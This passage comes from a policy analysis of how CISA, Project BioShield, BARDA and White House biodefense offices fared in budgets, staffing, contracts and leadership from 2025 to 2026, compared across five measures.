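| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | −74% |
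| Whole agency, including a few positions elsewhere | 3,732 | 2,649 | −29% |

The two divisions closest to the stated core mission would have lost the smallest shares, which is consistent with the administration's account. Officials said most of the cybersecurity division's reduction came from vacancies and employees who were already leaving. The deepest proposed cuts were to the staff who analyze risks across industries and those who keep in touch with companies, state governments and foreign partners.

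The main disagreement is over whether those people are peripheral. Private companies and local governments own most of the power, water and telephone systems CISA is supposed to protect. Outside federal networks, the agency mostly works by warning, advising and bringing people together, so cutting outreach also cuts infrastructure protection. Budget officials answered that the remaining outreach staff would focus on supporting the federal agencies responsible for each industry, and that free training materials already existed for organizations with little money. They proposed to save $45 million on cyber training and to hand bombing prevention and school safety to state and local governments.

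The chemical-plant program accounted for 224 of the positions to be cut and $40 million of the proposed savings. Its legal authority had lapsed in 2023, before Trump returned to office. Without it, the request would still have removed 859 positions, or 23 percent. The administration planned to phase out the chemical inspectors and other field staff, along with CISA's voluntary chemical security programs.

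### What Congress enacted for fiscal 2026

Congress did not pass a full-year budget for the Department of Homeland Security until April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. The delay came mainly from a dispute over immigration enforcement and had little to do with cybersecurity. After federal agents shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats refused to fund the immigration agencies without new limits on their conduct. Funding lapsed for a few days at the start of February and again from February 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

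The second funding lapse lasted 76 days. It ended when Republican leaders moved the immigration money to a separate bill and the House passed the rest by voice vote, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs Bill Funding Homeland Security, Ending Record Shutdown* (2026). The Senate had approved the same package without opposition a month earlier. CISA's place in the Department of Homeland Security strengthens its defense label, but it had also tied the agency's budget to the department's most divisive work.

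Reports of the final amount conflict, and some give a reduction of about $135 million. The law itself, U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), appropriates $2,218,634,000 for CISA's operations and $386,464,000 for its procurement and construction, a total of $2.605 billion. That is almost $300 million below the fiscal 2025 level, according to SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*.

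Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) compares the new amount with "approximately $3 billion" when Trump returned to office. Rounding makes the drop look larger than it is, at nearly $400 million. The House Appropriations Committee also lists $146 million reallocated from earlier appropriations to sustain CISA's "core mission functions." If all of that reaches the agency on top of its new money, what it can spend falls by only about half as much.

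Trump asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by about 17 percent, and Congress cut it by about 10 percent. This result falls between the two predictions for enacted money. If hawks and contractors protect the program, Congress should have restored most of the funds Trump wanted to cut. It restored less than half, but it did not accept his full cut. The reduction looks deliberate. The same law gave most of the department slightly more than in fiscal 2025, including increases of 2 percent for airport security and 4 percent for the Coast Guard, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*.

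In a statement that accompanies the law, legislators directed CISA to keep enough staff for its work, at least 10 regional offices, and one cybersecurity adviser devoted to each state or territory. They also kept the $39.6 million for election security that the administration had proposed to eliminate. The act makes the dollar amounts in the statement's table binding, but a general duty to keep "sufficient" staff is much harder to enforce.

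A separate provision, which applies across the department, bars it from shifting funds in a way that cuts a program's personnel by 10 percent or more unless it notifies the appropriations committees 30 days in advance. The provision does not let the committees block the shift. The department measures such cuts against its first monthly staffing report under the new law. CISA had already lost more than a quarter of its staff by then, so Congress in effect protected the agency at its reduced size.

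### How many people left

According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in January 2026. That is a loss of about 900 people, or 28 percent, though most accounts say a third. House Democrats wrote in a letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) that nearly 1,000 people had "left or been removed from active service" by mid-2025. They described this as about one-third, but 1,000 out of 3,300 is 30 percent. The share may since have come closer to a third. Acting director Nick Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that more staff had left during the shutdown, but he gave no number.

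Staffing figures in official documents measure different things. The 3,732 in the 2026 request is the number of funded positions, including vacant ones, while Defense One's figures of 3,292 before the proposed cut and 2,324 after it are numbers of employees. Only Defense One's figures can fairly be compared with the number of people at work.

The administration had asked to reduce CISA's workforce by 968. By January 2026, more than three months before Congress enacted a budget, it had reduced it by 911, or 94 percent of the request. It did so largely through buyouts, early retirement and deferred resignation, under which employees stop work but draw their pay until an agreed date. None of these methods requires Congress to approve a smaller agency. The president did need legislation to change the agency's budget, and there he got a little more than half of what he wanted.

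Describing CISA's work as defense also did not exempt the agency from the government-wide effort to shrink the civil service. Its employees received the same kinds of offers to leave as other federal workers, although the January 2025 hiring freeze had made an exception for national security posts. Those who accepted may have included people the administration wanted to keep. By June 2025, departures had left nearly all of CISA's operational divisions and at least half of its regional offices without a permanent leader.

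### The 2027 request and its two price tags

Trump's fiscal 2027 budget, published in April 2026, proposed another deep cut to CISA. Axios reported a cut of as much as $707 million, and ProPublica's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) gave a similar figure. MeriTalk reported that CISA's own budget papers show a cut of $386 million. Both figures describe the same proposal, since each comes with the loss of 766 full-time-equivalent staff.

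The most likely explanation is that the two figures start from different years. Subtracting $707 million from the roughly $2.9 billion of fiscal 2025 leaves about $2.2 billion, as does subtracting $386 million from the $2.6 billion that Congress set for fiscal 2026. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the 2026 law was not yet final when the request came out, although negotiators had agreed on its CISA funding in January. If the inference is right, the $707 million covers two years of cuts, and the $386 million covers only the further cut from the 2026 level. Adding the two figures, or adding the $707 million to the 2026 reduction, would count some of the same money twice.

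The request would also cut 867 positions, but the cut could fall largely on vacant ones. If it is measured from the earlier total of 3,732, 2,865 positions would remain, which is more than the number of people CISA employed in January. Clark and Mannix write that the budget could require 900 more layoffs. That would depend on how much money is left for salaries as well as on the number of positions.

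The administration again proposed to cut 120 stakeholder engagement positions, this time out of 145, along with most of the offices it had targeted before and the election security program. It no longer emphasized censorship in its justification, writing instead that CISA would "continue to focus on its core mission areas and adapt to evolving policy direction." Congress had funded election security for 2026 even though Noem, who led the department, had told lawmakers in 2025 that the agency was "back on mission" and that its election units had been eliminated.

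Trump made these proposals two years in a row, the second time while officials were warning about hackers using artificial intelligence. A president who feared blame for the next attack would presumably have avoided them.

### The work that continued

In 2026 the federal government had to prepare for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, including Anthropic's Mythos. Former officials said that in earlier administrations CISA would have had a larger role in advising the White House on such a threat. According to Axios, Andersen joined early calls between the White House and technology companies but had little influence. CISA did not get access to Mythos at first, although other agencies did, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

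Much of this account rests on unnamed sources and on former officials who may miss their old influence. The facts about Mythos and the vacant AI post are more concrete. A draft executive order would have put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and given CISA a coordinating role. Axios called this a step down from CISA's existing central role in identifying flaws and warning about them.

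Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said at a November 2026 hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems that July and briefed state governments, including Michigan's. She was defending the program responsible, which she said the next budget would cut. Her example shows that the smaller agency could still find a threat and warn people about it. The cut she described also undermines the claim that only work outside the core mission is at risk.

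CISA's service appears to have become less dependable. Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to contact with threat information. Individual departures can matter a great deal in this work. Those who left include David Stern, who was chiefly responsible for a program that warns organizations about impending ransomware attacks.

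This evidence doesn't show how well CISA performed before the cuts. Axios notes that some experts already doubted its effectiveness at securing critical infrastructure. If they are right, cutting staff or meetings might reduce protection only slightly, and the administration's plan to concentrate on fewer tasks might even improve results. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told Axios that a secondary role for CISA with a focus on cybersecurity was "probably the best that we can expect now," which is more resigned than approving. Neither the critics nor the defenders have offered a measure of attacks prevented, so both argue mainly from the agency's activity and reputation.

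### A partial reversal

In March 2026, while the department was still shut down, Andersen announced plans to hire more than 300 people to fill gaps left by layoffs and voluntary departures. Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Noem that spring, told a House subcommittee in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people over roughly 12 months, possibly longer, once the Senate had confirmed a director. He did not intend to restore every lost position.

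These plans seem to contradict the budget request, as House Democrats said in their letter, but the difference in headcount is small. Adding 600 people to CISA's January workforce would bring it to 2,989, about 90 percent of its size before the cuts and only slightly above the 2,865 positions that the 2027 request may leave. Funding is a more serious problem, because the administration was planning to hire while asking for a lower budget.

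Hiring moved slowly. By September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to Andersen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). He was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. Even if all the prospective employees joined and nobody else left, they would replace little more than a quarter of the people CISA had lost by January. An administration can empty positions in a few months by offering paid leave, but to refill them it has to advertise the jobs, select and vet candidates, and persuade them that the jobs will last.

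CISA set out its new direction on October 26 in a strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. The main goals are to remove adversaries' footholds in critical infrastructure, strengthen the computers that control physical equipment, and concentrate on systems whose failure would do the most harm to national security, the economy and public safety. MeriTalk reports that the strategy calls for a review of core services to begin within 60 days, an implementation and measurement plan within 180 days, and a progress report within a year. The first evidence of results will come in 2027. CISA's defense justification is at least as strong as it was in 2018, but the agency's role is now narrower.

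### Two years without a confirmed director

Easterly left in January 2025, and acting directors have run CISA since then. Trump's first choice to succeed her, Sean Plankey, never received a confirmation vote. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, reportedly blocked him because the Department of Homeland Security had ended a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard. The White House withdrew the nomination on April 27, 2026. The vacancy therefore had a cause unrelated to hostility to CISA. A senator used the nomination to bargain over a shipbuilding contract, despite the importance of cyber defense.

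Trump left the post without a nominee for more than six months. On November 9 he chose Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data company with large defense and intelligence contracts. At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio called CISA "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He would not promise to seek more money or staff. MeriTalk reported that he offered instead to identify the agency's gaps and return to Congress if it needed funds, and that he told Slotkin, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security."

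That is a reasonable position for an outsider who has not yet seen the agency's internal figures. But it leaves the recovery plan without a committed advocate at the top, and Mullin had made the main round of hiring depend on the arrival of a confirmed director.

The hearing lasted less than an hour, and much of it concerned the politics that had gotten CISA into trouble. When asked, LoSapio said the events of January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol, were not an attack. He also declined to say who had won the popular vote in 2020. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said LoSapio had disqualified himself by showing a lack of independence from the White House, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*.

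Two senators, Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden and retiring North Carolina Republican Thom Tillis, then said they would place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold is a warning that a senator will object to the fast procedure for a vote. Senate leaders can overcome it, but only by using scarce floor time, which dozens of other nominees also needed before Democrats took control of the Senate in January 2027. If the session ends without a vote, the nomination normally returns to the president, who would have to resubmit it to a less friendly Senate.

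### CISA on the five measures

The table compares CISA in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, with the latest figures available in late November 2026.

| Measure | January 2025 | Latest position | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | 2018 act in force | 2018 act in force | 100% |
| Money | About $2.9 billion (fiscal 2025) | $2.605 billion (fiscal 2026) | About 90% |
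| Staff | About 3,300 | 2,389 (January 2026) | 72% |
| Leadership | Confirmed director | None for 22 months | 0% |
| Function | Federal network defense, infrastructure, elections, chemical security, outreach | Network defense and threat warnings continue, election work sharply reduced, chemical inspectors marked for phase-out in the 2026 request | No reliable figure |

The money score uses the amount Congress provided, which may be more than CISA spends, and adjusting for inflation would lower the score by a few points. The staff score is probably too high for the spring of 2026, after the shutdown departures, though new hires may have raised staffing since then. The zero for leadership means only that no confirmed director has served. Andersen ran CISA's cybersecurity division before he became acting director, and an experienced acting head can do much of the job.

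CISA kept its authorizing law intact and most of its budget. It lost far more in areas where the executive branch could act alone, although senators share responsibility for the leadership vacancy. This pattern fits the expectation that a president's discretion is the main danger to a defense-labeled program.

Function has no score because nobody has published a consistent count of CISA's services before and after the cuts. In an August 2026 letter to GAO, House Democrats acknowledged that "little is known" about the effects and asked how CISA's programs had changed, what its partners had noticed, and whether it was hiring people with the skills it had lost. GAO confirmed receiving the request and said it was deciding whether and when to do the work.

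## Funding and contracts under Project BioShield and BARDA

Project BioShield and BARDA spend most of their money on contracts with drug makers. CISA mostly supplies warnings and advice, so few companies lose sales when its staff shrinks. If contractors' support protects a program better than its security justification does, Project BioShield and BARDA should have fared better than CISA under the same president.

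### A market with one buyer

After the attacks of 2001, the Bush administration and Congress wanted medical countermeasures that drug companies had little reason to develop. Anthrax rarely infects people and smallpox no longer exists in nature, so a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product that no hospital would order. The federal government, which keeps emergency medicines and equipment in the Strategic National Stockpile, was the one important customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2014), companies could not tell whether the government would buy their product or what it would pay.

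President Bush proposed Project BioShield to encourage companies to develop biodefense drugs by promising that the government would buy them. Suppose a company must spend $200 million to develop an anthrax drug that has a 40 percent chance of working. A government promise to buy $600 million of the drug is worth $240 million on average, which might justify the attempt if manufacturing is cheap. If the company sees a 30 percent chance that a later president or Congress will break the promise, the average falls to $168 million, less than the cost of development. BioShield needs durability more than most programs do because a company may have to trust the promise for ten years.

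A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an agent, such as anthrax, is a material threat serious enough to affect national security.
2. The health secretary decides that the data on a product support a reasonable expectation of approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten years. The original limit was eight.
3. The health secretary signs a contract that fixes the quantity and price. In 2011 this still required the agreement of the Secretary of Homeland Security and the approval of the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.
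4. The company develops the product. Since 2006 it has been able to collect up to half of the contract's value on the way, for reaching agreed milestones.
5. The company delivers the product to the stockpile and collects the rest. It can deliver before FDA approval, in which case officials would probably need an emergency authorization to hand the product out.
6. The government replaces doses as they expire, using the stockpile's own budget or BioShield money.

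BioShield cannot buy anything without a threat finding, so the defense label is a legal condition for its purchases. But executive officials make the findings. A 2014 House bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to review its list of threat agents, and products aimed at any agent it dropped would have lost their eligibility.

### VaxGen and the creation of BARDA

The Senate passed the Project BioShield Act by 99 votes to 0 in May 2004, and the House passed it by 414 to 2 in July. Congress had already put $5.593 billion into a special fund the previous autumn for purchases through fiscal 2013, with $3.418 billion of it available in the first five years. Few civilian programs start with near-unanimous support and ten years of funding, and BioShield is good evidence that a defense justification can help a program secure both. The timing also helped, since the anthrax letters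 had been sent less than three years earlier.

Under the first contract, the health department agreed in November 2004 to pay VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. The vaccine proved unstable, and the FDA would not let VaxGen begin a clinical trial that the contract required it to start by December 18, 2006. The department canceled the contract the next day, according to *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. VaxGen kept only about $2 million, for security upgrades at its plant.

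GAO found that officials and VaxGen never had a clear, shared understanding of what would make the vaccine acceptable. According to GAO, VaxGen also said the department had raised the standard for its vaccine by buying BioThrax, an older anthrax vaccine, as a stopgap. The program's design was also flawed, because BioShield originally paid only on delivery and left the company to finance years of trials and factory work alone. Large drug companies could afford that but mostly stayed away, and small ones such as VaxGen took the contracts instead, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*.

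The failure of the VaxGen contract could have ended the two-year-old program, but Congress had already voted to fix it. Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act on the day the department canceled the contract. The act created BARDA to fund the expensive middle stage of development, between basic research and a finished product, and introduced milestone payments. The government thus took on much of the risk that had ruined VaxGen. BARDA's remit also included natural outbreaks, so the program was no longer justified only by the threat of attack.

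### Where the $5.6 billion went

The canceled contract left the fund with more than $4 billion unspent, according to a 2007 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Congress soon used the money for other purposes.

| Use of the ten-year fund | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases under BioShield contracts | $3,309 million | 59% |
| Moved to BARDA for development of countermeasures | $1,825 million | 33% |
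| Moved to the National Institutes of Health for basic research | $304 million | 5% |
| Moved to pandemic influenza preparedness | $137 million | 2% |
| Rescinded | $25 million | Under 1% |

The ten-year BioShield appropriation protected biodefense spending better than it protected the purchases it was meant to fund. According to the 2014 Congressional Research Service report, Congress removed two-fifths of the fund, which it had set aside for a single purpose. This shows how little one Congress can bind the next. But Congress canceled less than 1 percent of the fund outright, and about 80 percent of the money it removed went to BARDA, which develops products for BioShield to buy.

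Nearly all the transfers came from fiscal 2009 onward, after Barack Obama took office. For fiscal 2012, he asked to transfer up to $765 million, including $100 million for a new investment corporation. Congress allowed $415 million, all for BARDA.

When the fund expired in 2013, Congress switched to yearly appropriations and gave BioShield $255 million for fiscal 2014, less than half of the $560 million a year the original plan had allowed. Obama had requested only $250 million. Actual purchases had averaged just $330 million a year, which gave budget officials a reason to provide less. The Congressional Research Service also suggested that legislators might see less need for the program because no attack of the kind it was meant to counter had occurred since 2001. This decline is what one would expect if support depends on a felt threat.

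Drug developers objected that yearly funding made it harder to win over their own managers and outside investors. However, the Pentagon and NASA run long, complicated purchases on yearly appropriations, and Congress softened the change by letting BioShield money remain available until spent. A longer advance appropriation can also leave a large unspent balance that later legislators are tempted to use for something else. The 2013 law that extended the program also increased executive discretion by letting the health secretary move up to $1.4 billion of BioShield money, half of the amount the law authorized, to BARDA over five years.

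### Yearly funding under three presidents

The table gives regular appropriations at points chosen to show the funding each president left behind. It omits emergency money, including the billions that BARDA spent on COVID-19 vaccines. The figures in 2025 dollars are adjusted for consumer price inflation, which is assumed to be 3 percent in 2026 and 2027.

| Fiscal year | President who signed | BARDA | BARDA in 2025 dollars | BioShield | BioShield in 2025 dollars |
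|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Obama | $275 million | $410 million | Ten-year fund | – |
| 2014 | Obama | $415 million | $560 million | $255 million | $350 million |
| 2016 | Obama | $512 million | $690 million | $510 million | $680 million |
| 2021 | Trump | $597 million | $710 million | $770 million | $910 million |
| 2024 | Biden | $1,015 million | $1,040 million | $825 million | $850 million |
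| 2026 | Trump | $1,050 million | $1,020 million | $850 million | $830 million |
| 2027 | Trump (request) | $760 million | $720 million | $725 million | $680 million |

Neither program's budget was cut when the presidency changed parties in 2017 or 2021. BioShield's budget grew by half during Trump's first term. Under Biden, BARDA's budget grew by 70 percent, while BioShield's rose more slowly than prices and lost about 7 percent of its purchasing power. The largest increases followed natural outbreaks rather than attacks. BioShield's budget doubled after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, and BARDA's rose most steeply after COVID-19. Both diseases still fit a defense argument. Ebola, for example, is on the list of material threats.

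Trump tried to cut spending in his second term. For fiscal 2026 he asked Congress to reduce funding for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health agency that contains BARDA and runs the stockpile, by 22 percent to $2.83 billion. Congress instead increased it by about 2 percent to $3.69 billion, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). Trump also wanted to reduce BioShield from $825 million to $725 million, but Congress raised it to $850 million. ASPR's spending plan (2026) shows BARDA's funding rising from $1,015 million to $1,050 million.

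Congress had restored less than half of the cut Trump sought at CISA, but here it restored the full amount and added more. This would be consistent with the companies that receive the money helping to defend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee still justified the spending on security grounds, describing ASPR's funding as preparation for "bioterrorism and other public health emergencies."

But Congress was generous to most health programs that year. The February 2026 law gave the whole health department 0.2 percent more than in 2025, and the bill containing it exceeded the president's request by 29.9 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. BARDA and BioShield did about 3 percentage points better than the department. Programs needed neither a defense label nor a contractor to survive the 2026 budget. ASPR's hospital preparedness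 grants, which go mainly to states and hospitals, kept their $240 million although Trump wanted to eliminate them. The Medical Reserve Corps, a volunteer program with no drug contractors behind it, also kept its $6 million.

The 2027 request again proposes $725 million for BioShield, a cut of 15 percent. BARDA's budget line falls by $395.6 million, but ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* explains that about $105 million of that is salaries moving to another account, so the real reduction is about $290 million, or 28 percent. Both proposed cuts to these defense-labeled programs are deeper than the 12.5 percent cut the White House requested for the health department as a whole.

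Trump's request cuts BARDA and BioShield but leaves pandemic influenza funding and the stockpile's program spending unchanged. It also adds about $325 million for a reserve of drug ingredients, meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. That increase equals more than three-quarters of the combined cuts. As at CISA, the administration used one security argument to justify taking money from programs that had been justified by a different one.

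### The mRNA reversal

The sharpest change came through contracts, which the health secretary could change without a new law. BARDA had invested in mRNA vaccines, which train the immune system by giving the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Manufacturers can adapt these vaccines to a new virus by changing the instructions, usually much faster than they can produce a vaccine in chicken eggs. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration awarded Moderna about $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza, including the H5N1 bird flu then spreading through American poultry and dairy herds.

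The new administration canceled the bird-flu award in May, saying the technology was still under-tested. On August 5, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development. HHS, the health department, put the total at 22 projects worth "nearly $500 million." Kennedy said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu," and that the money would go to safer, broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. The department named whole-virus vaccines as one alternative.

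Many scientists replied that Kennedy was applying the wrong test. COVID-19 vaccines protect only briefly against infection but considerably better against severe illness and death, which matter most in a pandemic. They also argued that relying on older vaccines would slow the country's response, because those vaccines take longer to make and a severe bird flu could kill the hens whose eggs some manufacturers need. Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, said he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said the decision would cost lives.

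Later evidence weakened the department's claim about influenza. In 2026 an advisory panel of the FDA, which is part of Kennedy's own department, unanimously supported Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. The vote doesn't show that the canceled bird-flu vaccine, a different product, would have worked, but it makes it hard to defend rejecting mRNA flu vaccines in general.

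The department's decisions on the 22 projects took several forms. It named only two terminated contracts, with Emory University and Tiba Biotech. It removed the mRNA work from three other agreements and rejected or canceled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi before signing any contract. It also restructured projects run jointly with the Pentagon, with companies including AstraZeneca and Moderna, so having a military partner did not exempt a project. The department let Arcturus and Amplitude finish their late-stage contracts to preserve what taxpayers had already paid for.

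The criteria went beyond technology. On the same day, BARDA ordered Vaxart to end part of its trial of a COVID-19 vaccine pill, which does not use mRNA. Enrollment fell by about half, to just over 5,000, and the expected funding eventually fell by about $116 million, to $345 million, according to Vaxart (2026). BARDA released a further $29 million in June 2026 for the company to complete the trial.

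Products against anthrax, smallpox and radiation fared much better in this period. The 2027 budget plans include smallpox vaccines and treatments, Ebola countermeasures, products against nerve agents, and a treatment for the low platelet counts that radiation causes. ASPR says 17 active BioShield programs are delivering products to the stockpile or to reserves that manufacturers hold for the government.

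The administration kept funding some pandemic products as well as defense ones. It kept $308 million a year for pandemic influenza, and BARDA still reports enough domestic capacity to make 660 million doses of vaccine antigen, the active ingredient, within six months of receiving a suitable virus. In August 2026 BARDA expanded a prize for new antiviral drugs to $150 million. The first winners are working on viruses such as dengue, Zika and West Nile, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The heaviest losses were among vaccines whose technology or target disease Kennedy distrusted. Most countermeasures against deliberate attack involved neither, so their survival is weak evidence that the defense label protected them.

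A signed contract also gives a company only limited protection, because federal agencies can normally end it for the government's convenience. The agency then pays the contractor's costs and a share of profit on completed work, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. BARDA's legal authority and appropriation both survived 2025 intact, but neither required the secretary to continue any particular vaccine project.

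### The anthrax vaccine as a test of contractor influence

Five companies accounted for 91 percent of BioShield's $3.3 billion in purchases through 2013. Emergent BioSolutions received $700 million for BioThrax, and Cangene received another $700 million for anthrax and botulism treatments. Emergent bought Cangene in early 2014, combining two suppliers that had accounted for 42 percent of the first decade's purchases.

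Federal funding for Emergent's anthrax vaccines has continued through every change of president since 2005. The government bought BioThrax through BioShield in 2005, 2006 and 2007 under Bush and in 2012 under Obama. In 2016 BARDA signed a contract for a successor vaccine, Cyfendus, which the FDA approved in 2023 under Biden. On September 1, 2026, Trump's health department added about $24 million to that contract, according to Emergent BioSolutions (2026). The company also announced an order of up to $21.5 million for BioThrax from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War.

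Officials do not appear to have matched anthrax vaccine purchases closely to need, which suggests that the threat alone does not explain them. GAO found in 2007 that the Department of Health and Human Services had no effective plan to limit waste as BioThrax expired. In 2021 The New York Times reported that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had consumed nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade. As an established supplier with a factory to keep open, Emergent had an obvious interest in repeat orders and was well placed to get them.

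The industry also lobbies for the programs as a whole. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), a coalition of companies that make countermeasures, asked Congress for $1.4 billion for BARDA's existing work and $1 billion for BioShield in fiscal 2026. Congress provided $1.05 billion and $850 million, respectively. The Alliance made the same request for 2027. Congress provided more than the president wanted to spend but considerably less than the companies asked for, which suggests that they have moderate influence at most.

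Two cases count against a purely commercial explanation. VaxGen held the largest BioShield contract at the time and lost it as soon as it missed a deadline. In 2025 Pfizer, Sanofi, AstraZeneca and Moderna, all far larger than Emergent, could not stop a health secretary who disliked the technology from ending their projects. However, much of that work was still at the proposal or research stage, and these companies sell most of their products to other buyers. Emergent, by contrast, had a licensed vaccine, a working factory and repeat government orders.

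Contractor influence therefore seems strongest once a company delivers a finished product that has to be replaced as it expires. The defense label still matters, because BioShield could not have bought the anthrax vaccine without a threat finding, but much of the pressure to keep buying comes from the supplier. The effects of the threat and the supplier cannot be fully separated in the anthrax case, because anthrax remained on the threat list throughout and Emergent made the only licensed vaccine for most of this period. An official who cared only about the threat would also have bought from Emergent.

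### Both programs on the five measures

The table compares the end of the Biden administration with the latest position in 2026.

| Measure | BARDA | Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Founding law in force, 100% | Founding law in force, 100% |
| Money | $1,050 million against $1,015 million, 103% | $850 million against $825 million, 103% |
| Staff | 268 budgeted for 2026, no reliable comparison | No separate staff, run by BARDA |
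| Leadership | Acting head of ASPR in April 2026, 0% | The same |
| Function | New mRNA vaccine work ended, most other work continues, no reliable figure | Purchases continue, no reliable figure |

Both founding laws are permanent, although parts of the pandemic preparedness law that authorizes BARDA expired in 2023. After inflation, each program has about as much money as in 2025. The staffing figure comes from budget papers that list exactly 950 posts for ASPR in 2025, 2026 and 2027, which looks more like a planning assumption than a count of people. The zero for leadership, like CISA's, means only that the Senate-confirmed post had no confirmed occupant. John Knox held the post above BARDA in an acting capacity, and he may do the job well.

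How well BARDA is functioning is harder to judge because drug development takes so long. It reported ten newly licensed countermeasures in fiscal 2025, against a target of four, but most of the decisions behind them date from earlier administrations. The effect of ending mRNA work will show up years from now, or in the next pandemic. The 22 mRNA projects that were ended were worth nearly half of BARDA's appropriation for one year, but they made up a smaller share of its work, since such projects run for several years and some drew on emergency money.

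BioShield's own counts are not much more helpful. ASPR says in one place that companies have delivered 27 of the 39 supported products, and in another it reports 34 deliveries. From 2027, ASPR will publish yearly counts instead of cumulative ones, which will make comparison with earlier years difficult.

Even with stable funding, the programs may not be able to do all the work assigned to them. The stockpile is due to take over up to 13 more products by fiscal 2029, but its budget has not kept pace with the cost of everything the government says it should hold, according to a multiyear plan from ASPR (2026). Federal health agencies estimated that BARDA needs $33.2 billion over three years, about six times what it would receive at 2026 levels, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Agencies have an incentive to estimate high when they are asked what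 they need rather than what they expect to get.

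## White House biodefense and pandemic offices across administrations

Project BioShield and BARDA have founding laws, large appropriations and suppliers who want repeat orders. The White House staff who coordinate the response to epidemics and biological attacks had no law of their own until 2022 and have never had contractors or much of a budget. Since 1998, presidents of both parties have mostly placed them within the national security staff. Their history shows how much a defense label protects a program with little other support.

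An outbreak response requires coordination because no single department controls everything it needs. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, several parts of the NSC each handled a piece of US policy, and gaps in traveler screening led some governors to quarantine returning medical workers. President Obama then put Ron Klain in charge. Klain's team routed all travelers from the affected countries through five airports and had local health departments monitor them for 21 days, which required aviation, border, health and state officials to act together. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led US foreign disaster assistance at the time, uses this example in Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* to argue that the White House needs a permanent team.

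### Opened after emergencies, closed by the other party

Kenneth Bernard, a physician in the US Public Health Service, joined the Clinton White House in 1998 to work on international health threats and later led a new health and security office on the NSC. According to Bernard's account in *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020), an Annenberg Public Policy Center fact check, George W. Bush's administration abolished the post in 2001 and reopened it a year later, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. Bernard returned as special assistant to the president for biodefense. His Hoover Institution biography describes a job centered on chemical, biological and radiological attacks by states or terrorists, so the defense label had become more explicit.

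Obama's administration closed the office again in 2009 and divided its work among the NSC directorates for preparedness, international development and nonproliferation. None of the three focused mainly on biodefense or health security, according to Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020). After the Ebola outbreak, Obama created a directorate for global health security and biodefense.

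Sources date this directorate's creation differently. CSIS, a Washington research group, gives the fall of 2016 in *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*. Klain says only that Obama created it after the defeat of Ebola in 2015, and Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, links it to Ebola's emergence in 2014. The CSIS date is the most precise, and the Annenberg fact check also gives 2016. If the CSIS date is right, the directorate was only a few months old when Trump took office.

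| Unit | Opened | Preceding emergency | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC health and security office | About 1998 | – | Bush administration closed it in 2001 |
| Bush's biodefense office | About 2002 | Anthrax letters | Obama administration closed it in 2009 |
| NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense | 2016 | Ebola in West Africa | Trump administration merged it into a weapons directorate in 2018 |
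| The same directorate, restored | 2021 | COVID-19 | Renamed, then empty by the end of July 2025 |
| OPPR | 2023, under a 2022 law | COVID-19 | Empty by the end of June 2025, one official from July 2026 |

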